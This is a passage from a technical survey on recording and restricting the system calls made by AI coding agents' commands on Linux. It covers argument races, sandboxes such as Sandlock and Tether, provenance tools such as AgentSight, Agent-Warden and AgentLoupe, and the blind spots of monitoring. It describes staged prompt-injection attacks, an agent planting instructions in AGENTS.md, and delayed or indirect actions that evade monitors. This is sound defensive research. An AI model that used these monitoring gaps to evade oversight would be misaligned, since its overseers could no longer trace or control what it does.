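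Recording this way takes more work. Internal functions can change from one kernel version to the next, so a tool that depends on them may break after an update. Tracepoints are more stable, but they exist only where kernel developers have added them. Dileo warns that some calls have no suitable point to record from, or none that gives access to every argument. He blames this mostly on Linux.

The audit subsystem avoids much of the problem because kernel developers put its logging in the kernel's code, at places where the values are safe to record. Dileo examined how it logs the command line of a new program. The kernel first copies the command line into the memory it is preparing for the new program, and the audit code then reads that copy. The audit code therefore avoids the usual mistake, even though it reads from user memory.

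Reading arguments when the call returns is a partial remedy. Some data, such as the contents of a file being read, are in the program's buffer only after the kernel fills it, so Tetragon has an option to read the buffer on return. An eBPF program can also fail to read an argument at entry because the kernel hasn't yet touched the page of memory that holds it, and waiting until the return avoids this failure.

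The race remains for a path, though, and Dileo points out that a slow call leaves more time for it. Waiting for the return is also a problem when the call creates a new process. The child may start running before its parent's call returns, and a recorder that relies on the return to learn the child's ID will then miss the child's first actions. Dileo recommends attaching to a point that the kernel reaches just before it starts the child.

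The developer would do best to read paths and network addresses from inside the kernel, and to read results and any data the kernel has written when the system call returns.

### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for commands and scripts that AI agents run on a developer's computer. It combines several of these remedies and needs no administrator rights. Sandlock assigns each rule to the earliest mechanism that can enforce it soundly, and denies any operation that no mechanism can check without a race.

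Sandlock gives the kernel the rules that are known in advance. Landlock enforces which folders the code may read or write and which TCP ports it may use, and a seccomp filter blocks dangerous calls that Landlock doesn't cover. Sandlock won't start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, where this protection would be weaker.

Decisions that depend on what the program is doing at the time go to a supervisor through seccomp notification. When a program tries to connect to a server, the supervisor duplicates the program's socket. It copies the address from the program's memory once, checks the copy against the list of permitted servers, and uses the copy to connect the duplicate socket. It never tells the kernel to continue the original call, so the kernel doesn't read the address from the program's memory. The supervisor confirms that the call is still waiting both before and after it reads the address,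 as the Linux manual pages require. This use is compatible with the manual's warning about seccomp notification because the supervisor performs the operation instead of approving it.

That doesn't work for `execve`, the same call that Ostia could not delegate. The software that runs the agent may need to see the command line of each new program, for instance to detect when package installation has finished and the tests are about to start, so that it can cut off network access for the rest of the run. But the process itself has to make the call, so the kernel will read the command line from the process's memory after the supervisor has read it.

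Sandlock handles this by freezing every thread and process that could write to that memory. The supervisor finds them through `/proc` and its own records, stops them with ptrace, reads the command line and only then lets the call proceed. It also tracks the creation of new threads and processes so that it doesn't miss any. If the system doesn't permit this, for example because its security settings block ptrace, Sandlock refuses the call.

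The supervisor does not show file paths to the agent's software. Wang and Zheng leave decisions about paths to Landlock, where these races don't arise. They also treat the command line as a signal for tightening the rules and rely on the other mechanisms for containment, because a hostile program can rename or reimplement a tool.

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's speed on a machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen processor and 8 GB of memory. Starting a trivial command took about 5 milliseconds longer than without a sandbox. Docker, a widely used container system, took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock. The database Redis handled about 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

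The slowdown is easier to see when the supervisor has to handle each message. For a short exchange of 256 bytes between two sandboxed programs, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The slowest 1% of exchanges took at least 114 microseconds, compared with 33 without a sandbox. Wang and Zheng consider this unimportant for agents, whose requests to a language model take between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. A test suite that exchanges thousands of small messages with a local server would be more affected. If the policy restricts only TCP ports, Landlock can enforce it in the kernel with no extra overhead per message.

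Tracking new processes for the freeze also takes time. In a test that created 1,000 sandboxed copies of a process, each copy took about 530 microseconds, and most of that time went to this tracking. Without the command-line feature, Sandlock could create copies about 30% faster.

The evidence for Sandlock's security is weaker. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, all of which gave the expected result. For example, Sandlock blocked reads and writes outside the permitted folders and refused a connection to a server that wasn't on the list. Other checks covered limits on memory and the number of processes. All ten are fixed cases that test whether the rules work at all, and none has a second thread changing an argument during a call. The claim that Sandlock is safe from argument races therefore rests on its design, which follows the published advice. Wang and Zheng call the evaluation preliminary.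 They did run an unmodified `pytest`, a common tool for running Python tests, so running the agent's test suite is a realistic use for Sandlock.

### Values and their meaning

Copying a system call's arguments into protected memory stops the program from changing them after the monitor has checked them. This prevents what Watson calls syntactic races, but not semantic races, in which the same value comes to refer to something else.

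Janus copied each path into a kernel buffer, which fixed its text. The copied path was absolute, so changing the working directory didn't affect it either. But any directory named in the path could still be replaced with a link before the kernel reached it. In 2004, Garfinkel and colleagues knew of no filtering sandbox with a working solution to that race. Copying also didn't help with shared descriptors, whose numbers are passed by value. Garfinkel had suggested a kernel module that would let the monitor lock a program's descriptors and working directory during a check. He thought this was feasible because the locks would affect only that program, but he didn't know how they would affect performance.

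The remedies that cope when a name comes to refer to something else do so by keeping hold of the original object. Ostia's helper opens the file and hands over the descriptor, Landlock checks the inode, and Sandlock's supervisor connects its own duplicate of the socket.

The same applies to the log of the agent's tests. The kernel's copy of a path reliably records the path a test requested. To know which file the test opened, the developer also needs an identifier for the file, such as its inode number and the device it is stored on, recorded when the kernel opened it.

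## When the arguments do not show the effect

Even if a log contains exactly the arguments that the kernel used, a developer may not be able to tell from them what the program did. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* shows the entry that auditd writes when an ordinary user tries to display `/etc/ssh/sshd_config`. The entry has several records with the same serial number. The first gives the system call's number, four arguments, the program (`/bin/cat`), the user and the result, which is `success=no` with exit code -13, meaning that the kernel refused permission. The argument that should name the file is only a memory address, `7fffd19c5592`. Another record gives the working directory, and another gives the file's path, inode number and device.

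The working directory, the inode and the result each add information that the arguments don't give. The entry doesn't show what the file contained or why the user wanted to read it.

### One path, several files

A Janus policy listed files by their full names, so Janus had to work out the full name for each path a program used. In Garfinkel's example, it had to resolve `../foo` to `/tmp/foo`. The full name depends on the process making the call as well as the text of the path. A process can use the `chroot` call to change its root directory. After that, a path that starts with `/` leads to one file for the program and to another for a monitor that still uses the ordinary root. Even two processes of the same application can have different roots. If the path ends in a symbolic link, the monitor must also determine whether to follow it, since some calls act on the link itself.

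Unlike the races over paths, these errors can occur even when nothing changes during the call. The monitor can read the path correctly and still resolve it from the wrong starting directory.

Garfinkel blames the duplication of kernel code. A monitor that resolves paths itself reimplements something the kernel already does. Its version may miss unusual cases from the start and may become wrong when the kernel changes. He found the same kind of mistake in recent bug reports about network services, several of which had serious faults because their programmers initially got path resolution wrong.

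Janus avoided this by letting the kernel resolve each path on behalf of the monitored process. Solaris, another Unix system, has a system call that returns a file's full name, but Garfinkel warns that processes can still have different views of the file system. If the monitor makes that call for itself, it may get a name that is correct in its own view but not in the program's.

Containers have made such differences common. A container normally has its own mount namespace, a private arrangement of the directory tree. If the agent's tests run in a container, the file at `/app/tests/data/dates.csv` inside it may have a different path on the host, and another container may have its own file at the same path. *CLARION*, by Chen, Irshad and colleagues (2021), describes a provenance tracker for services that run in containers. According to Houssel and colleagues, the tracker builds on auditd's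 records and identifies which mount namespace each path name belongs to. They also describe ConProv, a later system intended to correct unreliable path resolution inside containers.

One file can also have several names over time. *ProvMark* (Chan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2019) compared how three provenance recorders recorded the same system calls. For a call that renamed a file, SPADE produced two nodes, one for the old name and one for the new. OPUS produced about a dozen. CamFlow attached the new path to its node for the file, and its additions for the rename did not include the old path. The developers of all three systems considered their own output correct.

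Logging rules can refer to either a name or an inode. Red Hat's *Auditing the system* explains that a rule that watches access to a file translates the path into an inode, but a rule that watches execution of a path can work even if no file exists there yet.

### What a descriptor number stands for

When a shell runs `sort names.txt > sorted.txt`, it opens `sorted.txt` and connects it to descriptor 1 before the sort program starts. The sort program then writes its output to descriptor 1, and its write calls contain only the descriptor number, a buffer address and a length. To learn where the output went, someone reading those calls has to go back through earlier ones, including some made by the shell.

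Garfinkel gives the example of `ioctl`, a call that performs miscellaneous operations on an open descriptor. Before allowing or denying such a call, Janus might have to check whether the descriptor refers to a file or a socket, whether the program may write to it, and which options are in force, but the arguments contain none of this information.

A monitor can try to infer a call's effect from a record of what the program did earlier. This is tempting because it needs no changes to the kernel and is faster than querying it. Janus's faulty record of descriptors came from this approach. The call that binds a socket to a port doesn't state the protocol, so Janus recorded the protocol under the descriptor number when the program created the socket, and looked it up when the program asked to bind. If the program had duplicated a descriptor in the way the developers overlooked, the record could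 list a UDP socket as TCP, and Janus would allow a bind that the policy forbade.

Adding the missing call to the notes would have fixed this one error, but the developers thought it safer to query the kernel. Garfinkel advises against keeping a copy of the kernel's state in the monitor, and recommends writing policies that depend on as little state as possible, since each extra fact can become wrong.

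That advice is harder to follow when the calls are logged and read later. Janus could query the kernel while the program waited, but by the time the developer reads the test suite's log, the tests have ended and their descriptor tables no longer exist. The recorder must store either what each descriptor referred to at the time of each call or enough of the history to reconstruct it.

Recorders differ in how much of that history they keep. Chan and colleagues found that OPUS recorded the duplication of a descriptor, while SPADE and CamFlow did not record it directly. Their later entries can still be correct, because the changed descriptor table can affect how they record later file operations. Recorders can also miss history from before they started. SPADE has an option to check `/proc` for information about processes that were already running.

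*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs each of an agent's commands in a disposable layer over the file system, infers from the system calls what the command did, and keeps the changes only if a policy allows them. To infer what a command did, the system still has to reconstruct first which process started which and what each descriptor referred to, including pipes between programs and redirected output.

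### Contents and encrypted requests

The arguments of a write call are a file descriptor, the address of the data and the number of bytes. If a log includes the earlier calls that set up the descriptor, it can show that a test wrote 4,096 bytes to `report.txt`. It usually can't show the contents, because security tools seldom record them.

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an agent that has access to a sensitive list of a company's servers. The agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website. It then copies the server list over the report and uploads the report again with the same command. In both uploads the program opens the same file, reads it, connects to the same site and sends data. The second upload leaks the server list, but a monitor can recognise the leak only if it has kept track of the copy.

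Tether does this with labels. The user marks files as sensitive or secret, and when a program copies a file, Tether gives the destination the source's label. In the example, the status report becomes sensitive, and the policy blocks the second upload. The monitor doesn't need to read the report because the policy checks only its label.

Assigning the labels involves some guesswork. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, the system calls don't reveal whether any data from `a.txt` went into `b.txt`. Tether assumes that it did, and if the script has read several files, it treats the output as a combination of all of them. Sistla and colleagues explain that no method can recover the exact flow of data from system calls in general, so they chose to assume too many connections rather than risk missing one.

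Sistla and colleagues also measured some of the harm from this caution. They replayed 1,590 recorded runs of agents doing legitimate work, and Tether wrongly blocked 74 of them. It blocked 17 of the 74 because a command had read files labelled secret or sensitive. Typically, an agent had searched the whole disk for some text, and the search program had opened every file, including the secret ones, whether or not the agent used them. Tether could not tell from the system calls whether an agent was doing this or collecting secrets. Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of monitoring by system calls. It affected only about 1% of the legitimate runs, but they point out that real attacks are rare, so most of the commands that such a monitor blocks in practice will be harmless.

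Network requests are even harder to interpret. The call that opens a connection contains an address and a port, but many websites can share one address. With HTTPS, the program encrypts its request before passing it to the kernel, so even a monitor that saved every byte would have only encrypted data. If one of the agent's tests contacts a code-hosting site, the log shows the connection and perhaps the amount of data, but not whether the test downloaded a package or uploaded the project's source.

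A monitor can read the request only before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. Tether routes traffic through a local proxy, a program that forwards each request and records its web address, headers and body. Tether then checks both the site's name and its numerical address against the policy, so a program can't hide the real destination behind a false name. So far, however, Tether decrypts HTTPS only for the simulated websites in its experiments. The proxy in *AgentBouncer* (2026), another monitor for coding agents, does decrypt HTTPS, but for other kinds of connection its decision-making model receives only the host and port.

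### Refused calls and delayed effects

A monitor that records a call on entry logs a request that the kernel hasn't yet granted. The call may still fail because the file doesn't exist, the user lacks permission, or a security module such as SELinux blocks it. Unless the monitor also records the outcome, the log will show a failed call as if it had succeeded.

Houssel and colleagues treat the outcome as essential for provenance. A refused attempt shows an investigator what an intruder tried to do, but a graph of causes and effects should include only what happened. Most kinds of eBPF program need two attachments to get this right, one on entry to read the arguments and one on exit to read the result. An eBPF program on an LSM hook needs only one if it runs after all the other security modules, because it then runs only for operations they have allowed.

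Chan and colleagues compared how three recorders handle a failed call, in which an ordinary user tries to replace `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, by renaming another file. The kernel refuses. SPADE recorded nothing, because by default it collects only successful calls from the audit subsystem. CamFlow also recorded nothing, although it could in principle have recorded the refusal. OPUS recorded the attempt, but its graph had the same structure as for a successful rename and differed only in the return value, which was -1 instead of 0. An analyst who looked only at the graph's structure would conclude that the user had replaced the account list.

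A successful call can mislead too, because the effect that matters may come later. Suppose one of the agent's tests puts a short script in a folder, and the project's nightly build runs every script in that folder. The log of the test run records the creation of one small file. That night, the build system runs the script, which contacts an outside server. A log of the agent's own processes leaves out this connection, because the agent has finished by then and the process that makes the connection isn't one of its descendants.

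*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the file in which Linux keeps its scheduled jobs. A new entry there is normal if the user asked for a regular backup and alarming if the user asked for something unrelated. The system calls can be identical, and only the request that led to them separates the two cases. A harmful file doesn't have to contain a program. The paper also describes an agent that writes a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a text file of guidance for coding agents. A later session reads the file and carries out the instruction.

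Sistla and colleagues accept that Tether can't judge the purpose of an action. If an agent with permission to edit a source file puts harmful code in it, the edit breaks no rule about where data may go. They suggest adding a language model to examine such changes. The guarantees would then depend on the model's judgement.

### Matching system calls with the agent's instructions

For most programs, a monitor has no direct evidence of purpose. An AI agent is unusual because it receives its instructions as text, which passes over the network if the language model runs on a remote server. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this text to connect the model's instructions with what then happened on the machine.

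The tool uses eBPF to collect two streams of events. The first contains the readable text of prompts and responses, which the tool copies by attaching to the functions that an agent uses to encrypt outgoing messages and decrypt incoming ones. The second contains system activity such as new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events that don't come from the agent or its descendant processes.

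AgentSight then looks for three signs that a model's response caused an event. The process should be a descendant of the agent, the event should follow the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and the call's arguments should contain something from the response, such as a file name, web address or command. For example, all three signs are present if the model replies with the command to run the project's tests and a descendant of the agent starts with that command 200 milliseconds later. A second language model then reads the combined trace in the role of a security analyst and gives an explanation with a confidence score.

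Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight in three situations. In the first, they asked an agent to download and build a small project whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt led the agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, as if this were a step in the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model rated the trace as a likely attack because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated task. A log of system calls alone would have contained the same file and connection, but not the task to compare them with.

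In the second case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the wrong arguments, and the analysing model identified the repeated error as the cause. In the third, six coding agents delayed one another by competing for file locks. These cases show that the combined trace can be informative, but not how often AgentSight raises false alarms or misses attacks, since Zheng and colleagues tested one staged attack and report no error rates. Their claim that the three signs together establish causes "definitively" is too strong, because closeness in time and matching text are good clues but can also occur in unrelated events.

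Reading the encrypted messages also takes some effort. Many programs use a shared encryption library that a monitor can easily find, but some agents have the library built into their own program file. AgentSight's documentation lists Claude Code and Gemini CLI among the programs whose traffic the tool could not capture by default for this reason. Claude Code's file also lacked the function names. *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (eunomia-dev, 2026) describes how the developers found the functions by comparing byte patterns with open-source builds of Bun, the software that runs Claude Code. AgentSight can now locate them automatically when it starts the agent itself. The documentation warns users to treat the logs as sensitive because they can include the full prompts and responses.

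The nightly build remains a problem for this method. Bao and colleagues object that AgentSight follows only the agent's own process family, and that a window of a fraction of a second can't connect a response to an event hours later. They add that matching text can suggest that two events involve the same file but can't prove it.

### Marks that stay with the file

*Agent-Warden*, by Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), leaves out the prompts and concentrates on delayed effects. The tool marks the agent's process and then passes the mark on according to four rules:

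1. A new process inherits the mark of the process that created it, and keeps it when it loads a different program.
2. When a marked process writes to an ordinary file, the file becomes marked.
3. When an unmarked process reads from a marked file, the process becomes marked.
4. When a marked process ends, the process that created it becomes marked.

Cui and colleagues also write the rules as a formula. Let τ be a row of ones and zeros with one entry for each process and file, where 1 means marked. Each event has a source and a destination. For a write, the source is the process and the destination is the file, and for a read it is the other way round. Let C be a table of zeros with a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. The new row of marks is then

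τ′ = τ ∨ (τ ⊗ C)

where ∨ means "or" and ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition. For a single event, this means that the destination becomes marked if the source was marked, and everything else stays as it was. No event in the formula removes a mark. The tool doesn't build the table in practice, and simply updates the one entry that may change.

In the nightly build example, the test's process is marked because it descends from the agent, so the script it writes is marked too. When the build system starts a program that reads the script, the third rule marks that program, even though the agent didn't start it.

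Agent-Warden avoids several of the earlier misunderstandings. It attaches the mark to the file's inode, so renaming the file doesn't remove the mark, and it logs renames separately. It also waits for each file operation to return before updating anything. A read or write counts only if it transferred at least one byte, and a rename counts only if the kernel reported success, so a refused call creates no connection.

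Cui and colleagues built two ways to store the marks. One is a table indexed by process number. It works on older kernels, but the tool must delete old entries itself and handle cases where the kernel reuses a finished process's number. The other attaches each mark to the kernel's own record of the process or file, and the kernel discards the two together. This removes one way for the monitor's information to go out of date, as Janus's list of sockets did.

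Cui and colleagues tested the tool on a task in which a script started by an agent wrote a temporary file and had another program rename it. A separate script on the same machine, which the agent had not started, then had a program read the file. Agent-Warden recorded the whole chain, while Langfuse, a service that records what an agent application reports about its own activity, recorded nothing after the file left the application. They ran the task 30 times for each combination of two storage versions and two kinds of processor, and checked the graphs by hand. The graphs from all 120 runs contained every expected connection. The tool slowed its test workloads by no more than 3.5% on average. In another case they report, an independent service tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and the tool still linked the attempt to the agent.

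The repetitions show that the tool works consistently on a chain of events its developers designed to exercise the four rules, but not how many false connections it would make on a busy machine. The fourth rule will inevitably make some, because it marks a parent process even if the parent never uses its child's results. Cui and colleagues chose this to avoid losing track of short-lived helper processes. They also note that if the original parent has already ended, the mark may go to whichever process has adopted the child, such as the system's service manager.

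The marks may also not last through the delays that the tool is meant to cover, because they exist only in memory. They disappear when the machine restarts, or earlier if the kernel runs short of memory and drops its record of the file. Agent-Warden would therefore connect the nightly build with the agent's test only if the mark lasted until the evening. Cui and colleagues suggest storing marks on disk, which would take more time and upkeep. The tool also doesn't yet follow data through pipes, network connections or shared memory. Because it has no access to the prompts, it can show that a script came from the agent but not which instruction led the agent to write it.

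AgentLoupe combines the two approaches. Like AgentSight, it reads the agent's messages before encryption and after decryption. It numbers each independent prompt, and the number spreads between processes and through files and network sockets, much like Agent-Warden's mark. When the scheduled job runs, its events carry the number of the conversation in which the agent created the job.

Agent-Warden passes a label from a file to a process once the process has read some data, whereas AgentLoupe does so when the process opens the file. Labels that spread this easily can soon connect almost everything with everything else. To limit this, AgentLoupe switches to a new number whenever an agent receives a new prompt, and stores a reference to the old number instead of merging the two histories. It also never replaces a newer label with an older one.

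Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on Claude Code with two staged attacks, one through a scheduled job and one through an instruction file that a later session followed. In both, the tool traced the harmful action to the conversation that caused it. They acknowledge that two case studies are limited evidence and that they haven't measured how often the labels spread too far or fail to spread. To measure this, they would need test runs in which the true chain of causes is known in advance.

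## Effects that produce no intercepted call

Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe can pass labels on only through events they record. If one of the agent's tests changes a file or starts a container without leaving a recorded event, the labels do not reach that file or container.

Anderson's panel wanted the reference monitor to check every reference a program makes. A system call monitor can fall short of that even if it interprets each call correctly. A process may make a call before the monitor is in place. The process may also work on a file without making a call for each operation, or have another process do the work.

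### Interception inside the program

Some interposers run inside the traced program, because switching to a separate process at every call takes time. The simplest kind substitutes its own versions of the standard C library functions that most programs call to execute the trap instruction. This is fast, but Gómez Moreno and colleagues point out that it misses every system call that doesn't go through a replaced function. Developers also have to work out which functions lead to which system calls, which is hard in a large program.

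Other interposers rewrite the trap instruction so that it leads to their own code. On x86-64, the usual processor design for PCs and servers, the trap instruction is two bytes long, and an ordinary jump to an arbitrary address is longer and would overwrite the bytes that follow. An interposer named zpoline instead uses a two-byte instruction that jumps to the address held in a register. Programs always put the system call's number in that register before the trap, so call number 2 jumps to address 2. zpoline places its own code at the lowest addresses in memory, where these jumps land, and execution continues from there into the interposer.

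zpoline looks for trap instructions once, when the program loads, so it misses any code that the program generates or loads later. Its successor, lazypoline, finds them as they run. It uses Syscall User Dispatch, a Linux facility that interrupts a thread with a signal whenever the thread makes a system call. lazypoline handles the first call from each place in this slow way and rewrites the instruction there for later calls.

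Gómez Moreno and colleagues found that neither tool reliably intercepts every call, although the tools' developers presented them as flexible, general methods. Both interposers are libraries that Linux loads into the program, so they miss any system calls made before they load. Even `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, makes more than 100 system calls before that point. The library to load is specified in an environment variable, a setting that programs normally pass on to the programs they start. If a program starts another with a clean set of variables, the new program runs without the interposer. Harmless software does this too, and one of the researchers' test tools disabled their interposer this way by accident.

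Some requests never reach the kernel's entry point. For example, Linux gives each process a small library, the vDSO, that lets it read the clock without entering the kernel. The agent's tests of date handling might read the clock thousands of times, and none of those reads would appear in a log of system calls. This would rarely matter to a developer. It matters more to tools that run several variants of a program side by side and compare them, because they need to keep the variants consistent.

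Rewriting can also damage the program. Instructions on x86-64 vary in length, and the two bytes of a trap instruction can occur by chance inside a longer instruction or in data stored among the code. zpoline may overwrite these bytes by mistake. lazypoline avoids this in normal use, but an attacker who already controlled the program's execution could still cause it. lazypoline also rewrites code while other threads are running, without ensuring that both bytes change at once or that other processor cores pick up the change.

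Linux normally leaves low memory addresses unmapped, so a program that follows a null pointer crashes at once and the programmer can find the bug. With lazypoline in place, a mistaken jump to one of these addresses runs the interposer instead. zpoline checks for such jumps, but each process needs its own table covering the whole address space.

### How K23 combines the methods

Gómez Moreno and colleagues built K23 to avoid these faults. It decides which instructions to rewrite before the real run begins:

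1. The developer runs the program with harmless inputs, and K23 records the location of each trap instruction that the program executes. It stores the location as a position within a file, which stays the same even though Linux loads the file at a different address each time.
2. In the real run, a separate process intercepts calls with ptrace from the program's first instruction. It also turns off the vDSO, so that requests for the time become ordinary system calls.
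3. Once K23's own library has loaded, the ptrace process hands over what it has recorded and detaches. The library rewrites the instructions on the list in a single pass.
4. If the program makes a call from any other place, Syscall User Dispatch catches it, and K23 leaves the instruction as it is.
5. When the program is about to load a new program, the ptrace process attaches again and makes sure that K23's library will be included.

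K23 also stops the program if it tries to turn off Syscall User Dispatch. The list of known locations is short, ranging from 7 for a command that prints the current folder to 92 for the database Redis, so checking for stray jumps takes little memory. Calls from a location missing from the list are slower, but K23 still intercepts them. That would help with code an agent has just written, since there may be no earlier run to learn from.

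The speed tests ran on a workstation with a 12-core Intel Xeon processor. In a stress test, a program made the same trivial call 100 million times. Other tests put Redis, the SQLite database and two web servers under heavy load. The ranges cover versions of each tool with and without optional safety checks.

| Interposer | Stress test: time relative to no interposer | Servers and databases: average speed relative to no interposer |
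|---|---|---|
| zpoline | 1.13–1.16 | 98.3–98.9% |
| lazypoline | 1.38 | 98.3% |
| K23 | 1.28–1.39 | 97.9–98.6% |
| Syscall User Dispatch alone | 15.30 | 56.7% |

K23 is therefore about as fast as the tools it improves on, and much faster than using Syscall User Dispatch for every call. The interposers in these tests only passed calls on, so a monitor that examined or recorded arguments would be slower.

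K23 handles all nine faults that the researchers list, while zpoline handles four and lazypoline three. The same team designed K23 to handle them, so this result is slightly less impressive than it sounds. The prototype also works only on x86-64 Linux.

A monitor in the kernel avoids most of this trouble, because every trap arrives at the same entry point whichever instruction caused it. The audit subsystem or a pair of eBPF programs would record the calls that `ls` makes while it starts. But kernel code can do more damage if it goes wrong. Gómez Moreno and colleagues note that attackers have repeatedly bypassed the verifier meant to keep eBPF programs safe.

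### Files mapped into memory

Even a complete record of system calls can omit what a program does with a file. A program normally makes a system call for each read or write, but it can also ask the kernel to map the file into its memory. It can then read and change the file by reading and writing that memory, without a system call for each access. The kernel loads the contents as needed and saves any changes.

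If one of the agent's tests updated `dates.csv` in this way, the log would show that the test opened and mapped the file. It would also show whether the test requested write access, because the program passes that option by value. It wouldn't show whether or when the test changed anything.

Monitoring file system events instead of system calls can also miss file accesses. Linux's fanotify facility notifies a program when other processes open, read or change files. According to *fanotify(7)* in the Linux man-pages, it does not report reads and changes made through mapped memory. It also misses changes that another computer makes to a file on a network drive.

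The Linux man-pages describe two more gaps that depend on how the developer sets up the monitoring. The same folder can be attached at several places in the directory tree, as often happens with containers, and a monitor that watches one of these places isn't notified of changes made through another. Watching the whole file system solves this. A monitor that watches individual folders has to add each new subfolder, and it can miss what happens there before it does. The man-pages also mention that, before Linux 3.19, one call that changes how much space a file occupies produced no notification. Kernel developers have to add notifications for each kind of operation, and they can overlook one.

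Mapped files are less of a problem for access control. A program has to open a file before it can map it, and must open it for writing to save changes through the mapping, so Landlock can refuse the open. A monitor that only records could treat every writable shared mapping as a possible write, much as Tether treats a script's output as depending on everything the script has read. This would produce some false entries but wouldn't miss a real change.

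Refusing all mapped files isn't practical. Linux maps a program's code and libraries into memory when it starts the program, so hardly anything would run.

### Requests queued in io_uring

io_uring is a Linux interface for programs that make very many requests, such as database servers. The program and the kernel share two queues in memory. The program adds requests to one queue, for instance to open a file or send data to a server, and the kernel puts the results in the other. The program can submit a whole batch with one system call, whose arguments include the number of requests but not their contents.

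A monitor that looks only at system calls can record that a process submitted io_uring requests without recording what they were. Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, acknowledges in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (2026) that seccomp filters have this limitation. Software that relies on such filters, like Docker, can do little except disable io_uring entirely, which he calls "not ideal".

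A monitor that read the queue from outside would bring back the race over arguments, because the program can change the memory that holds the queue. Having the kernel check each request as it takes it from the queue is safer. Axboe wrote an extension that does this with small filter programs of the kind seccomp uses. A process can pass its restrictions to the processes it starts. According to the *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.h*, Linus Torvalds merged the extension on February 10, 2026, for Linux 7.0. On older kernels, developers still have to choose between allowing io_uring and disabling it.

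Work on recording these requests began earlier, in 2021, when Schaufler and Moore's *Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring* presented a series of kernel patches. The audit code was written on the assumption that it was always handling a system call, so the first patch prepared it for use elsewhere. Other patches added audit records for io_uring, rules for choosing which operations to record, new LSM hooks, and controls for SELinux and Smack, two security modules that use the LSM framework.

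A companion set of patches for the audit tools, *Add uringop support*, gives io_uring operations their own record type and rule list, and adds options for searching and summarising these records. An administrator can easily miss that a rule for the system call that opens files does not cover the io_uring operation that does the same thing, and that the operation needs its own rule.

The older LSM hooks should also apply to io_uring, because a request to open `dates.csv` reaches the same inode whether it arrives in a queue or as its own system call. To log the agent's tests, the developer could record activity at those hooks, add audit rules for io_uring, or block the tests from using io_uring.

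### Work done by another process

A process can also affect a file or network connection without accessing it directly. Garfinkel warns that monitors tend to cover the direct paths to a resource, such as the call that opens a file, and miss the indirect ones. For instance, if a program crashes, the kernel may save a copy of its memory to disk, so a program forbidden to open files can still create one.

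More often, a program acts indirectly through a helper. Garfinkel's example is `nscd`, a service that looks up user accounts for other programs. A program sends a query over a local socket, and `nscd` reads the relevant files and replies. A log of the program's system calls shows the message but not the file reads. If the policy gives a malicious program too much access to the folder holding the socket, that program could also pose as `nscd` and give false answers to other programs.

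With containers, a helper can break the connection between an action and the person responsible for it. Linux stores a login identity with each process. The kernel sets it when a user logs in and never lets a process change it afterwards. Every process that descends from the login inherits it, even if the user switches to the administrator's account. Audit records include this identity, so they can show who was behind a change made by an administrator's process.

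In *Podman* (2018), Daniel Walsh of Red Hat used two container tools, Podman and Docker, to start containers that modified `/etc/shadow`, the file where Linux keeps users' encrypted passwords. Podman starts the container as a descendant of the user's command, so the audit record listed `dwalsh` as the login identity. The `docker` command sends a request to a background service, the Docker daemon, which starts the container. The daemon doesn't descend from anyone's login, so the identity in the record was "unset".

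Both records showed that something had changed the file, but only Podman's showed who had started the container. Walsh points out that if an attacker then deleted the Docker container, nothing on the system would reveal who had changed the file. Red Hat develops Podman, so he had a reason to favour it, but the difference comes from how the two tools start a container.

The same thing would happen if the agent's test suite used Docker to start a temporary database. A monitor that follows the descendants of the test process would record the `docker` command and its message to the daemon. But the database would run as a descendant of the daemon, so the log would omit its files and connections. A monitor that covers the whole machine would record them, but nothing in the process tree would link them to the tests.

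The helper can restore the link by recording who made each request. A 2017 audit record in Bugzilla, Red Hat's bug tracker, shows the Docker daemon doing this. The daemon's own login identity is unset, but it reports in its message that user 1000 asked it to start a container from the image `centos:7` and run `sleep` in it. An investigator can use this to connect the container to the user if the daemon reports the request truthfully. However, this record gives the container's process number as 0, so the investigator would have to match the record to the container by the container's name or by time.

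Service managers raise the same difficulty. Most Linux systems use the service manager systemd, which includes a command called `systemd-run` for running programs. According to the command's manual, the service manager by default starts the program as a new service in a "clean and detached" environment and becomes its parent. In scope mode, `systemd-run` remains the parent and the program inherits the caller's environment, but the service manager still keeps track of it. Scope mode therefore keeps the program within the family of processes that a monitor may be following, while in the default mode the monitor has to cover the service manager too.

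AI agents can add another layer of helpers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that run continuously and start work when they receive a chat message or a request from a website, or at a scheduled time. The assistant's software runs whatever commands the language model chooses. The process tree would lead back to that software regardless of who sent the message, so the assistant also needs to record which event led to each command.

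### Descriptors received from elsewhere

A process can read or write a file without making an open call if another process sends it an open descriptor over a local socket. Ostia relies on this, as its helper opens files for the sandboxed program. A service can receive descriptors in the same way. According to the `systemd-run` manual, a service may be able to use a descriptor passed to it but lack permission to reopen the file, because the access came from the process that opened it.

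Garfinkel describes two sandboxed programs, one allowed to read secret data but not use the network, and the other allowed to use the network but not read the data. If they can exchange descriptors, they can leak the data together, although neither opens anything that its own policy forbids. He adds that shared memory would also work, and that this is ultimately the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from passing information to anyone who shouldn't have it.

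A monitor can refuse messages between programs with different policies, or apply both programs' restrictions to each of them. A monitor that only records activity can attach to the kernel function that runs whenever a process receives a new file descriptor, as in Tetragon's example. The log entry would then identify the file, even if the monitor wasn't observing the process that opened it.

### What refusing a facility breaks

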